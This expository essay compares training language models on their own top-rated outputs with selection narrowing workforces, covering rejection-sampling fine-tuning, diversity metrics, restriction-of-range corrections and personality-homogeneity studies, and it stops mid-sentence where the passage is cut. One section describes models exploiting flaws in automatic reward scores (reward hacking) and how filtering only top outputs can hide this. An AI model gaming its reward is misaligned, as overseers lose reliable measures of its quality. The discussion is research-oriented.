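# Does repeatedly training on top-rated outputs narrow model behavior the way selection narrows workforces?

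## How models are trained on their own top-rated outputs

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. It picks each piece at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, which yields a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. Much of the text for this second phase now comes from models. A developer has a model write many outputs, scores them, discards the low-scoring ones and trains on the rest.

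A developer might have a model write sixteen answers to an arithmetic word problem and keep the one with the highest score. The developer repeats this for thousands of other prompts and trains the next model only on the answers kept. An employer who tests sixteen applicants and hires the top scorer does something similar, and repeated selection of this kind can narrow a workforce. Personnel psychologists have studied the consequences of such hiring for more than a century.

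### From picking an answer to training on it

Researchers call the score a reward, whether it comes from a model that predicts human ratings, a program that checks answers or a person. The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The model generates n outputs for a prompt, and the user gets only the one with the highest reward. This works, but the model has to generate n outputs for every prompt. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) found that in machine translation, a model trained on selected outputs needed fewer than ten samples to match the reward that the starting model reached with 200.

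Training on best-of-n outputs moves that computation to the training phase. One version is reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT). The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it as a cycle of sampling a batch of outputs, keeping those with high rewards, and fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning here means adjusting the model to give the kept outputs a higher probability.

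Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on every output that passes a filter, however many pass, instead of ranking outputs against each other. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 solutions to each question in a set of grade-school word problems, dropped the wrong ones, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Their 7-billion-parameter model produced about 53 correct solutions per question but only about five distinct ones, and training on these raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model produced about 89 correct solutions per question but fewer than three distinct ones, and the training brought no gain, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety.

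A quality threshold also changes the mix of prompts in the training data, because it keeps many answers to easy prompts and few or none to hard ones. Best-of-n leaves the mix unchanged because it keeps one output per prompt, even when every output is bad. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems, 34 of which the model could rarely solve. Those 34 problems accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the filter.

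Iterated self-training repeats the cycle, with each round sampling from the latest model. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced this loop as expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow search program, the expert, looked for good moves, a neural network learned to imitate them, and the improved network then guided the next search. Later work on language models mostly got its better examples by sampling and filtering instead of search.

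Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write out its reasoning before each answer, trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. They noticed that the loop eventually stalls because problems the model never solves add nothing to the training set. To fix this, they showed the model the correct answer as a hint, had it reason backward from the answer, and then deleted the hint from the training example.

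ReST, the method of Gulcehre and colleagues, scored translations with a learned reward and raised the minimum score for keeping them from 0.7 to as high as 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each increase left a better but smaller training set. ReST also kept the original human translations in the training data so that the model would not drift too far from them. Its successor, described in *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), dropped the human data but restarted every round from the base model, as STaR had done, whereas ReST continued training the model from the previous round. Restarting undoes any narrowing in the previous model's weights, so narrowing can carry over only through the selected texts.

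These methods are in common use. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls rejection-sampling fine-tuning a standard way to train software agents, and *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) traces it through reports on the Qwen, Kimi and GLM models. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for agents that act in the physical world, describes one case in detail. The model's developers sampled four lines of reasoning per query from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, then filtered them for correct answers and by two other criteria, which left about a million examples. They then went back to the pretrained model, trained it on these examples, and gave it a second stage of reinforcement learning.

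### How reinforcement learning differs

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model directly so as to raise its expected reward, and the resemblance to filtering is close enough to write down. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zelikman and colleagues give the direction in which the model should change as

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is a problem, yᵢ its correct answer, and r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ the reasoning and answer that the model sampled. The factor 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is zero for every wrong answer, so those terms vanish. What remains is an instruction to make the correct samples more probable, which is what fine-tuning on them does.

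The match between filtering and reinforcement learning is exact only while the samples come from the current model. According to Singh and colleagues, the main distinction is that standard reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples as the model changes, while the filtering methods draw a large fixed batch and train on it for some time. The two approaches also treat failures differently. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the weights are zero.

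Chaudhry measured how much these differences matter, using the same prompts and the same checker for both methods. On his test problems, the base model scored 67.3%, one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning 66.9%, three rounds 70.1% and GRPO 77.8%. Going from one round to three closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO. The rest could come from GRPO's use of failures or from its more frequent resampling (300 times versus three), and the experiment can't separate the two. It also covers only one synthetic task and one small model. *WHALE* (2026) describes an intermediate online variant, which draws fresh samples throughout training but learns only from the accepted ones. Findings about reinforcement learning are therefore relevant to training on filtered outputs, but whether each one applies needs checking.

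### Outputs as applicants

The vocabulary of hiring fits most of this quite well.

| In hiring | In training on selected outputs |
|---|---|
| Applicants | Sampled outputs |
| Predictor: the score that decides who gets in | Reward |
| People hired | Training set |
| Selection ratio: the share of candidates chosen | One in sixteen for best-of-16; the pass rate for a filter |
| Criterion: the later measure of success | Later evaluation |
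| Validity: the correlation between predictor and criterion | Correlation between the reward and that evaluation |

The last two rows need careful reading. An employer rates each hired person's work. A developer can also evaluate each kept output, for instance by having experts grade it, but more often tests the next model as a whole. This is like judging a company by its profits, and the developer learns much less about whether the score picked the right candidates.

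Two bigger differences have opposite effects. A model trained on selected outputs generates the next round's candidates, so the effects of selection can build up in a way they don't when new employees have no part in producing the next applicants. But a developer has all sixteen answers on disk and can grade the fifteen rejected ones whenever it seems worth the money, while an employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Gulcehre and colleagues consider it an advantage of ReST that people can inspect the data for signs that the model is exploiting the reward. Whether they would see such signs depends a good deal on whether they also look at the rejected outputs.

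The question about narrowing has two parts. The first is whether each new model's outputs differ less from one another than the previous model's did. The second is whether training only on selected outputs makes a bad reward harder to notice. A reward only approximates what the designers want, their true objective, and may depart from it systematically. Gulcehre and colleagues saw an online reinforcement-learning algorithm quickly learn to exploit flaws in two automatic translation scores. Looking for such flaws only among top-rated outputs runs into a problem psychologists call restriction of range, in which the scores vary so little that their correlation with quality is misleading.

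Either effect can occur without the other. An exact checker for sums may cut sixteen different answers down to one correct answer, which reduces the variety but hides nothing. If a reward favors a confident tone, the kept answers may differ in every other respect and look as varied as before. But the training set then has no hesitant answers to compare them with, so it can't be used to discover that confidence has little to do with truth.

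### Levels and measures of diversity

"Diversity" can mean variation among a model's repeated answers to the same prompt, among its answers to different prompts, or among the answers of different models. A model can vary its wording each time it answers a prompt and still turn every reply, whatever the prompt, into a numbered list. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes repetition by one model from similarity between models. Similarly, in hiring, every company might employ a varied staff, but if all companies use the same test, they might all employ the same mix of people.

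Best-of-n compares only outputs for the same prompt. It can still reduce diversity across prompts if the reward favors the same features everywhere, and across different developers' models if their rewards are similar.

The oldest measures of output diversity count words. One of them, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the total number of n-grams. It detects repeated phrasing but can give the highest score to sixteen paraphrases of one idea. Embedding distance is meant to fix that. A separate model converts each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The measure is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, averaged over all pairs.

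An embedding similarity score needs a baseline, because answers to the same prompt share a topic however original they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical cosine similarity at around 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts, and at 0.70 to 0.72 for answers to the same prompt that express truly different ideas. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 may therefore not be near-duplicates.

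Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow from ecology a way to express diversity as a number of kinds. Put the similarity of every pair of n outputs into an n-by-n table, divide the table by n and compute its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which are never negative and sum to one. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all n outputs are identical and n if they have nothing in common. If sixteen answers form four equal groups, identical within each group and wholly different between groups, the score is 4. With eight such groups, the score doubles to 8, while the average pairwise distance rises only from 0.80 to 0.93. Friedman and Dieng criticize average distance for this loss of sensitivity and advise using their score alongside a measure of quality.

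Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If one model always solves half the problems and never the rest, and another solves every problem half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 16, the first is still at 50% and the second is above 99.9%. Researchers therefore treat pass@k at larger k as a sign of diversity. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses it this way, alongside a count of different answers. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO raised the accuracy of single samples from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, while pass@64 went from 98.0% to about 96%, a change too small to mean much on 100 problems. But pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers, so a model that repeats one correct solution to each problem sixteen times still has a perfect pass@16.

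Measures of diversity can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared a base model with its finished reasoning version on story writing. The finished version's wording was more varied, with a length-adjusted version of distinct-n rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more similar to each other, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

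### Why removing errors lowers the figures

Wrong answers vary widely, so they raise diversity scores. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that random tokens would score highest of all. Any training that removes mistakes will therefore tend to lower diversity scores, even if nothing of value is lost.

Of the sixteen answers to the word problem, five might reach the correct result by one method, three by another, and eight might each be wrong in a different way. If answers count as identical when they share a method or an error, and as wholly different otherwise, the Vendi score is about 7.9. Removing the wrong answers lowers it to about 1.9.

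The two correct methods keep their ratio of five to three if the model learns the training target perfectly. Singh and colleagues describe the target of each round as q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y | x), the old probability of an output multiplied by its reward, so a reward of 0 or 1 gives every correct output the same boost. A reward that also favored short answers would change the ratio. It could eliminate the longer method and lower the score from 1.9 to 1. Only this last drop is a worrying kind of narrowing, because it removes a correct method.

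A single diversity score for all outputs doesn't separate removed errors from lost ideas. Karouzos and colleagues compute embedding distance once over all answers and once over only the correct ones. Shypula and colleagues count the different valid outputs and divide by the number of samples. On this measure, the word problem scores 2/16 both before and after training, as long as the sixteen new answers still include both methods. They could check whether programs were valid by running them, but they had to use another language model to grade the quality of stories. In open-ended writing, telling a removed error from a lost idea therefore depends on another imperfect score.

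## Restriction of range in hiring data

An employer who hires by test score can usually check whether the test works only on the people hired. They all scored well, so their scores fall in a narrow range, and most of the differences in their job performance come from other things. This restriction of range makes the test's validity, its correlation with job performance, lower among employees than it would be among all applicants, and can make a good test look almost useless.

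Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, use 5,000 simulated people to show how much restriction of range can lower a correlation. Test scores and performance correlate .60 in the full group but only .398 among the half with the highest test scores.

### Why a valid test looks weak

Suppose average performance rises in a straight line with test score, and luck, motivation and everything else scatter people around that line by the same amount at every score. Hiring only high scorers changes neither the line nor the scatter, so ten extra points still go with the same average gain in performance. But the scores of those hired vary less, so they account for a smaller share of the variation in performance.

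Let R be the correlation between score and performance among all applicants, and r the correlation among those hired. Let S be the standard deviation of the score among all applicants, s the standard deviation among those hired, and u = s/S the fraction of the original spread that remains. Then

r = u·R / √(1 − R² + u²·R²)

Under the root, 1 − R² is the scatter, which selection leaves alone, and u²·R² is what remains of the score's contribution. Solving for R gives the correction that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1903:

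R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

For the simulated group, Dunbar and Linn's correction raises the correlation from .398 to .577, close to the true .60. The employer must have kept the rejected applicants' test scores, but the correction doesn't require data on their job performance.

This formula covers direct selection, where the employer chose people by the same score it now wants to evaluate. Often the employer wants to evaluate something else, such as a new test that it gives to existing staff. Hiring restricted the range of that test too, but only indirectly, through its correlation with whatever score the employer used at the time. Let Z be the score used in hiring, X the other test and Y performance. Rxy is the correlation between X and Y among all applicants, rxy the correlation among those hired, and so on for the other pairs. Let k = 1 − u² be the fraction of the variance of Z that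 selection removed. Then

rxy = (Rxy − k·Rzx·Rzy) / √[(1 − k·Rzx²)(1 − k·Rzy²)]

The subtraction in the numerator takes away part of the relation between X and Y that runs through Z. The two factors under the root are the reduced variances of X and Y. If X and Z are the same test, this becomes the formula for direct selection. The correction, which goes from the people hired back to the applicants, is

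Rxy = (rxy + c·rzx·rzy) / √[(1 + c·rzx²)(1 + c·rzy²)], with c = 1/u² − 1

The correction an employer should use depends on how it chose people. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, warn against using the direct formula after indirect selection, or the reverse. Dunbar and Linn give an example of the first mistake. When they select the top half of a simulated group on Z, the correlation between X and Y falls from .60 to .414. The indirect formula raises it to .590, but the direct formula, which treats X as the selecting score, raises it only to .540, even though X and Z correlate .90.

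### The better test can look worse

Direct selection usually lowers a correlation more than indirect selection does, so comparing an employer's hiring test with a test it doesn't use is unfair to the hiring test. Dunbar and Linn work through an example with two tests. Among all applicants, the hiring test, Z, has a validity of .50 and the other test, X, has a validity of .45. The two tests correlate .50 with each other.

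| Share of applicants hired | Standard deviation of Z | Apparent validity of Z | Apparent validity of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | .50 | .45 |
| 70% | .70 | .38 | .37 |
| 60% | .65 | .35 | .36 |
| 50% | .60 | .33 | .35 |
| 30% | .52 | .29 | .33 |
| 10% | .41 | .23 | .31 |
| 5% | .37 | .21 | .30 |

The 30% row follows from the two formulas, with u at .515 and k therefore about .735. For Z, the numerator is .515 × .50, or .258, and the root is .904, which gives .29. For X, the numerator is .45 − .735 × .50 × .50, or .266. Each factor under the root is 1 − .735 × .25, or .816, so the root is also .816, which gives .33.

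An employer that hires 60% of applicants or fewer would conclude from its own staff records that X is the better test. If it then switched to X and kept hiring the top 30%, its next set of records would make Z look better, with an apparent validity of .40 against .25 for X by the same formulas. The employer could keep switching tests indefinitely, each time based on its own data.

### Pilots admitted whatever their scores

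The formulas rest on assumptions, so it helps to examine a case where low scorers were let in, as the US Army Air Forces did in 1943. It normally screened candidates for flying duties twice. A written Qualifying Examination rejected between a quarter and a half of applicants, depending on the period. A longer set of tests then gave each remaining man a score from 1 to 9, called a stanine, for each flying job. Men who failed normally did not enter pilot training, so there was no record of how they would have done.

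Flanagan (1948), in *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces*, describes officers' objections to a study that would recruit men regardless of their test scores. Some thought it unwise to risk revealing serious defects in procedures that seemed to be working. Others said that the tests had already proved their value, or that such research belonged in peacetime. The Air Forces approved the study anyway, and about 40 local boards recruited men who were physically fit and had no criminal record. The men's service records left out their stanine scores, so the flying schools could not know who had scored badly.

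Of the 1,143 men who started training, 265 became pilots. Flanagan reports that 113 of the 199 men with pilot stanines of 7 to 9 graduated, compared with 16 of the 442 men with stanines of 1 to 3. The stanine's correlation with success was .66. Normal screening would have excluded most of the low scorers, removing much of the evidence that the score predicted success. If the Air Forces had admitted only the top 30% by pilot stanine, the correlation among the men admitted would have been about .41, according to the formula for direct range restriction.

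Flanagan also measured the effect of the first screen alone. He computed each test's validity for success in the first two stages of training using 1,036 men, then again using only the 540 who had passed the Qualifying Examination. The validities fell by about .05 on average, and the pilot stanine's fell by about the same amount. The formulas predict roughly this modest a drop, because the examination removed fewer than half of the men and restricted the other tests only indirectly.

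Individual tests varied a good deal around this average. In *The Classification Program*, DuBois (1947) finds that validity generally fell most for the tests that correlated most with the Qualifying Examination. A test of general information correlated .63 with the examination, and its validity dropped from .46 among all the men to .35 among those who passed. A test in which men worked the rudder controls of a mock cockpit correlated only .22 with the examination, and its validity stayed at .40. General information was therefore the better predictor among all the men, but rudder control was better among those who passed, which shows the reversal in Dunbar and Linn's table occurring with real people.

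The indirect formula fits these numbers well. If the examination had a validity of .50 and passed 58% of the men, roughly as it did, the formula predicts .34 for general information and .37 for rudder control. The observed values were .35 and .40, and with samples of this size, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

### Unrelated qualities that seem opposed

Selection can also create a correlation where there was none. For example, we could roll two dice many times and keep only the rolls that total nine or more. When the first die shows a three, the second must show a six, but when the first shows a six, the second can show anything from three to six and averages 4.5. Across the ten qualifying combinations, the correlation between the dice is exactly −.5, although neither die affects the other.

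Suppose a company gives equal weight to a technical test and a rating of social skill, and hires the applicants with the highest totals. Anyone hired with a poor technical score must have a high social rating, and anyone hired with a poor social rating must have a high technical score. Among the company's staff, technical people will then seem to be worse with others, even if the two qualities are unrelated among applicants.

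The indirect formula gives the size of this effect. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, note that the sum of two unrelated scores correlates .71 with each of them. Setting Rxy to 0 and the other two correlations to .71 reduces the formula to

rxy = −(k/2) / (1 − k/2)

Among the people hired, the two qualities look more opposed as the company becomes more selective. Their correlation is −.47 when the company hires the top half of applicants, −.58 when it hires the top 30% and −.71 when it hires the top tenth.

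Carretta and Ree warn that selected samples can give a correlation the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. They imagine a psychologist who tests five predictors of first-semester grades on students already enrolled. Two predictors are statistically significant, one of them unexpectedly negative. The psychologist sees no reason to correct for selection and discards the other three. But the college had already selected these students, so the negative sign and the three nonsignificant results are unreliable.

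Hiring on the sum of two scores also makes staff more alike in overall ability, but not in whether they lean toward one skill or the other. When the company hires the top half of applicants, the spread of total scores falls to .60 of its original value, while the spreads of technical skill and social skill each fall to only .83. The spread of the difference between a person's two scores doesn't change, because among applicants that difference is unrelated to the total.

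### How much spread remains in other traits

The same reasoning applies to any trait an employer did not select on. After selection on Z, the standard deviation of a trait X is √(1 − k·Rzx²) times its original value. The table gives results for normally distributed scores.

| Correlation with the selecting score | Top 50% hired | Top 30% hired | Top 10% hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (the score itself) | .60 | .52 | .41 |
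| .71 | .83 | .80 | .76 |
| .50 | .92 | .90 | .89 |
| .30 | .97 | .97 | .96 |

Hiring the top tenth of applicants on a score removes more than half of the spread in that score, but only about a tenth of the spread in a trait that correlates .50 with it. Even very strict selection on one score therefore leaves people nearly as varied as before in most other ways.

Results like these are the basis of a large revision in personnel psychology. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that the field had overcorrected for restriction of range and so overestimated the validity of many hiring methods. Their revised average validity estimates are mostly .10 to .20 lower than earlier ones. Most of the methods that ranked high before still do, but structured interviews now rank first.

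Their argument starts from the fact that most validity studies give a test to current employees, whom the company hired in some other way, so any restriction of range on the test is indirect. Sackett and colleagues looked for correlations between different kinds of hiring measures and found none above about .50. At a correlation of .50, a trait keeps at least 90% of its spread unless a company hires a tenth of its applicants or fewer. Measurement error reduces the effect further. If hiring the top 30% would leave a trait with 90% of its spread, scores on a test of that trait with a reliability of .70 would keep 93%.

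However, few studies report how much applicants' scores varied. Meta-analysts, who pool the results of many studies, took the figure from the studies that did report it and applied it to the rest. In the studies that reported it, companies had often hired on the test itself. One European analysis of mental ability tests covered 120 studies but had correction factors for only 20. The average factor of 1.61, together with an allowance for unreliable performance ratings, raised the average validity from .29 to .62. Yet 78% of the studies had tested current employees, for whom Sackett and colleagues consider a factor near 1 far more likely.

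Some analysts had instead calculated the correction from the share of applicants hired. This assumes that an employer hires on one score alone, which is rarely true. Sackett and colleagues cite data from 174 American colleges, which admitted 62% of applicants on average. If admission had depended only on the SAT, a standardized entrance test, the spread of SAT scores among applicants would have been 1.54 times that among enrolled students. The actual ratio was 1.2, because much of the colleges' selection was based on other criteria.

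### The dispute over corrections

Oh and colleagues accept the formulas but reject the recommendation to leave studies of current employees uncorrected. They call it sweeping and think it rests on a guess about how employers hire. If a company hired on a combination of an ability test and an interview, each part would correlate at least .71 with the total, or .87 if the two parts correlated .50 with each other. In the second case, if the company hired half the applicants, the spread of ability scores among those hired would be .72 of the spread among all applicants. Oh and colleagues cite a similar average for ability tests, about .70. For personality traits they cite about .90, which would not surprise Sackett and colleagues.

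They also doubt that range restriction differs much between studies of applicants and studies of employees. Earlier meta-analyses had found similar uncorrected validities in both, which would be unlikely if scores were far more restricted in one. When applicant records are missing, they would estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national test norms and reduce it somewhat, because applicants for a particular job vary less than the whole workforce. In one dataset, the reduction was about 10%.

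Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) to a related critique by Oh. They said they favor correction whenever the necessary information exists, but object to it in meta-analyses where nobody knows how the companies hired. They think the settings that produce strong restriction are uncommon, so leaving out the correction usually understates validity only a little.

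The two sides therefore disagree about how closely, in practice, the tests under study resemble whatever got people hired, and much of that disagreement comes from lost records. The pilot data give Oh and colleagues some support, since the general information test correlated .63 with the examination that screened the men. But both were written aptitude tests, and the examination had a section on flying. Sackett and colleagues had already allowed for higher correlations between similar tests. For the typical study, which compares different kinds of measures, their position seems stronger, though the .70 average for ability tests is hard to reconcile with it.

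### When the corrections fail

Even with complete records, both corrections can be wrong because they assume a straight-line relation between scores and ratings, with equal scatter at every score. Normally distributed scores and ratings meet these conditions, but real ones often don't. For instance, if a test is too easy to separate the best applicants, the line flattens at the top. An employer who hires only from the top then sees only the flat part. The correction applies that slope to all applicants, so the corrected validity is too low.

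Less scatter at the top has the opposite effect. High scorers then stay closer to the line than other people do, so the correlation among them is misleadingly high, and the correction inflates it further. Dunbar and Linn report simulations of both problems when only the top tenth remains. Even with the right formula, a flatter line at the extremes made the corrected correlation too low by about .12 on average, while reduced scatter made it too high by about .04. (Both figures are on Fisher's z scale, which stretches large correlations slightly.) With both problems at once, it was too low by about .09. Other patterns can make the corrected correlation much too high, so an employer can't assume that it is conservative.

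Even so, tests on real data are fairly encouraging. Dunbar and Linn describe a study of seven Navy technical schools that had results for all their students. The researcher discarded the low scorers, corrected the correlations among the rest and compared them with the true values. The corrected figures were generally closer than the uncorrected ones, though they were often too high. Dunbar and Linn suspect that the measure of success, the number of days a student took to finish, had an awkward distribution. Carretta and Ree cite a similar test with aptitude scores in which the corrected value was closer every time.

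Correction also makes an estimate less precise, because it magnifies chance error along with the correlation. For 100 employees whose scores have half the spread of the applicants' scores, and whose corrected validity is .50, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is .092 before correction and .135 after. By Dunbar and Linn's figures, the employer would need about 117 more employees to get the original precision back. If the employees' scores had a third of the applicants' spread, it would need 328 more.

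A test's validity can fall when it is calculated only among selected people, even though the people themselves have not changed. When Flanagan left out the men who had failed the examination, for example, the validity of the general information test fell by .11. Selection does narrow the range of the score an employer hires on, but a low validity coefficient is not evidence that employees have grown alike in personality, background or outlook. Researchers have to measure those traits in actual workforces to find out whether they have.

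## Field studies of whether workforces grow alike

In 1987 the organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition theory. People apply to organizations that seem to suit them, organizations hire the applicants who seem to fit, and employees who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider expected this cycle to make the remaining employees more alike in personality, values and attitudes, which could make an organization slow to adapt when its market changes.

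Denton's *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (1999) describes this prediction as a restriction of range that develops over time. Hiring is only one part of the cycle. Employees may also grow alike because the work changes them, which psychologists call socialization, so finding similar people in a company is not enough to show that hiring made them similar.

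### Differences between organizations

The first large test was *Personality and organizations* (1998), in which Schneider, Smith and colleagues compared the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) scores of about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations. The MBTI is a questionnaire that places people on four scales: extraversion–introversion, sensing–intuition, thinking–feeling and judging–perceiving. Average scores differed between organizations by more than chance would explain, which Schneider and colleagues took as support for the theory.

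D'Amato and Michaelides (2020), who repeated the test in Europe in *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, report that differences between organizations accounted for 24% of the variance in managers' personality in the American study, or 16% after allowing for industry. The rest of the variance lies within organizations, so if p is the share between them, the typical spread within one organization is √(1 − p) of the spread among all managers. This is .87 for 24% and .92 for 16%. Even with the larger figure, a company's managers vary nearly as much as managers in general.

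The 24% probably also overstates the effect on any single trait, because it combines four scales. If it is one minus Wilks's lambda, a common statistic for this purpose, then four unrelated scales with 6.6% each would produce it. The spread on each scale among managers in one organization would then be 97% of the spread among all managers.

A difference between two companies' averages doesn't show that people within either company have become more alike. Suppose the managers at two companies have the same average orderliness score, and one company sends all its managers on a course that raises each manager's score by ten points. The averages now differ, but the managers within each company vary exactly as much as before.

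Bradley-Geist and Landis (2012), in *Homogeneity of Personality in Occupations and Organizations*, object that much of the support for Schneider's theory comes from this kind of indirect test. They measured similarity directly, as people's average distance from the middle of their own group. Among 1,103 managers from 25 organizations and 17 occupations, most groups were homogeneous on most MBTI scales, though people varied considerably on sensing–intuition. The direct test therefore also favored the theory. Giberson, Resick and Dickson (2005), in *Embedding Leader Characteristics*, studied 467 employees from 32 organizations and also found similarity within organizations.

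Some of this similarity may come from occupations. An accounting firm's staff may be alike because they are accountants, whatever the firm's hiring policy. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues (2009), in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, studied 6,582 people in eight organizations and eight occupations, and found more similarity within occupations than within organizations. Schneider and colleagues reduced this problem by studying only managers.

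### Agreement among European managers

D'Amato and Michaelides had MBTI scores for 2,745 managers from 165 organizations in 30 European countries. They report significant agreement in personality in only 10% to 39% of organizations, depending on the scale. These figures are the share of organizations that passed a significance test, not the degree of agreement within them. The average organization contributed only about 17 managers, and small groups often fail such a test even when their members are somewhat alike.

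The size of the agreement is more informative. One of their two measures is

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

where s² is the variance of scores in a group and σ² is the variance if people were spread evenly along the whole scale. A group of identical people scores 1. But real managers cluster toward the middle, so even a random group of them scores well above 0. D'Amato and Michaelides acknowledge that their choice of σ² makes groups look more homogeneous than they are. Their scales run from −30 to 30, which makes σ² 300, so the value for random managers follows from the standard deviations in the full sample.

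| MBTI scale | Random managers | Same organization | Same country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–introversion | .32 | .37 | .39 |
| Sensing–intuition | .52 | .57 | .57 |
| Thinking–feeling | .60 | .66 | .63 |
| Judging–perceiving | .32 | .39 | .35 |

Managers in the same organization agree only slightly more than random managers do. More organizations passed the test on sensing–intuition and thinking–feeling, but this is largely because European managers vary less on those scales. The averages in the table don't support D'Amato and Michaelides's conclusion that people are more alike within countries than within organizations. They based it on over half the countries passing, but the sample had about 92 managers per country, so a similar amount of agreement was much more likely to be significant for a country than for an organization.

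In their other analysis, differences between organizations accounted for 4.1% of the variance in managers' scores on sensing–intuition, 3% to 4% on thinking–feeling, 1.5% on judging–perceiving and 0.3% on extraversion–introversion. Even at 4.1%, the standard deviation among managers within an organization is 98% of the standard deviation among all managers.

These results may be closer to the American ones than they look. The European shares come to 9% or 10% when combined across scales as described above, and that is the figure to compare with the American 24%. The American method also counts chance differences between group averages as real, while the multilevel model in the European study accounts for them.

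Both studies used the MBTI, so the choice of questionnaire can't explain the remaining gap, but it does limit what either study can show. Denton mentions critics who consider the MBTI unfit for serious research, although it captures four of the "Big Five" traits that most personality psychologists now use (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness). It has no scale for the fifth, neuroticism.

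### Applying, hiring and leaving

None of these studies separates the parts of the cycle. In an early study of the first part, attraction, Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1989), in *Do People Make the Place?*, offered people jobs at two imaginary organizations, one that rewarded individual results and one that rewarded contributions to the group. Those who chose the first had a somewhat stronger need for achievement but otherwise differed little from those who chose the second.

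Denton compared 87 managers of a bookstore chain, all women, by length of service. If misfits leave, managers with long service should vary less than recent hires. Their judging–perceiving scores did vary less, with a standard deviation of about 21 points among managers with more than five years of service and about 30 among those with less than a year and a half. But their extraversion–introversion scores varied more, with a standard deviation of about 28 compared with 22 for the recent hires. None of the differences was statistically significant.

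Denton then compared 15 of the chain's sales districts. Districts with longer average service had significantly less variation in judging–perceiving (a correlation of −.61) and significantly more in extraversion–introversion (.63). Neither correlation is very reliable, because each district had only about five managers. Long-serving managers may also differ from recent ones because the company hired them years earlier, by different standards.

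Following the same companies over time avoids some of these difficulties. In-Sue Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, estimated what each part of the cycle contributes. *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, an article from the Fox School of Business at Oh's university, describes the sample as employees of three South Korean companies: a manufacturer, a bank and a pharmaceutical company. The researchers measured the Big Five traits and counted a fall in a trait's standard deviation as narrowing.

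Employees became more alike within companies, to varying degrees, and selection contributed more to this than attraction or attrition did. Attraction contributed most to the differences between companies. Employees within companies became most alike in extraversion, while the differences between companies grew most in neuroticism.

Hiring can matter most within companies while applying matters most between them. If all three companies prefer outgoing applicants, hiring narrows the range of extraversion in each without making the companies differ more from one another. If anxious people avoid the bank, its applicants differ from the other companies' before anyone is hired.

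This is the most direct evidence that hiring itself makes workforces more alike, but it comes from only three companies in one country. Although hiring contributed the most to the change, its effect may still be small because the overall change was small.

### Choosing similar people or becoming similar

Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, studied occupations instead of organizations, but they used a German survey that follows the same people for years, so they could see what people were like before they entered a job and after they had stayed in it. The survey measured the Big Five with 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 7. They measured the distance between two people by adding up their differences on all 15 questions, so it could range from 0 to 90.

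In 2005 the average distance was 23.43 for all pairs of people and 22.83 for pairs in the same occupation, a difference of less than 3%. Noise in short questionnaires hides some similarity, but even if half the variance in the answers were noise, people in the same occupation would still have about 95% of the overall spread.

Rossetti and colleagues then tested three explanations for this similarity, each over four periods between 2005 and 2017:

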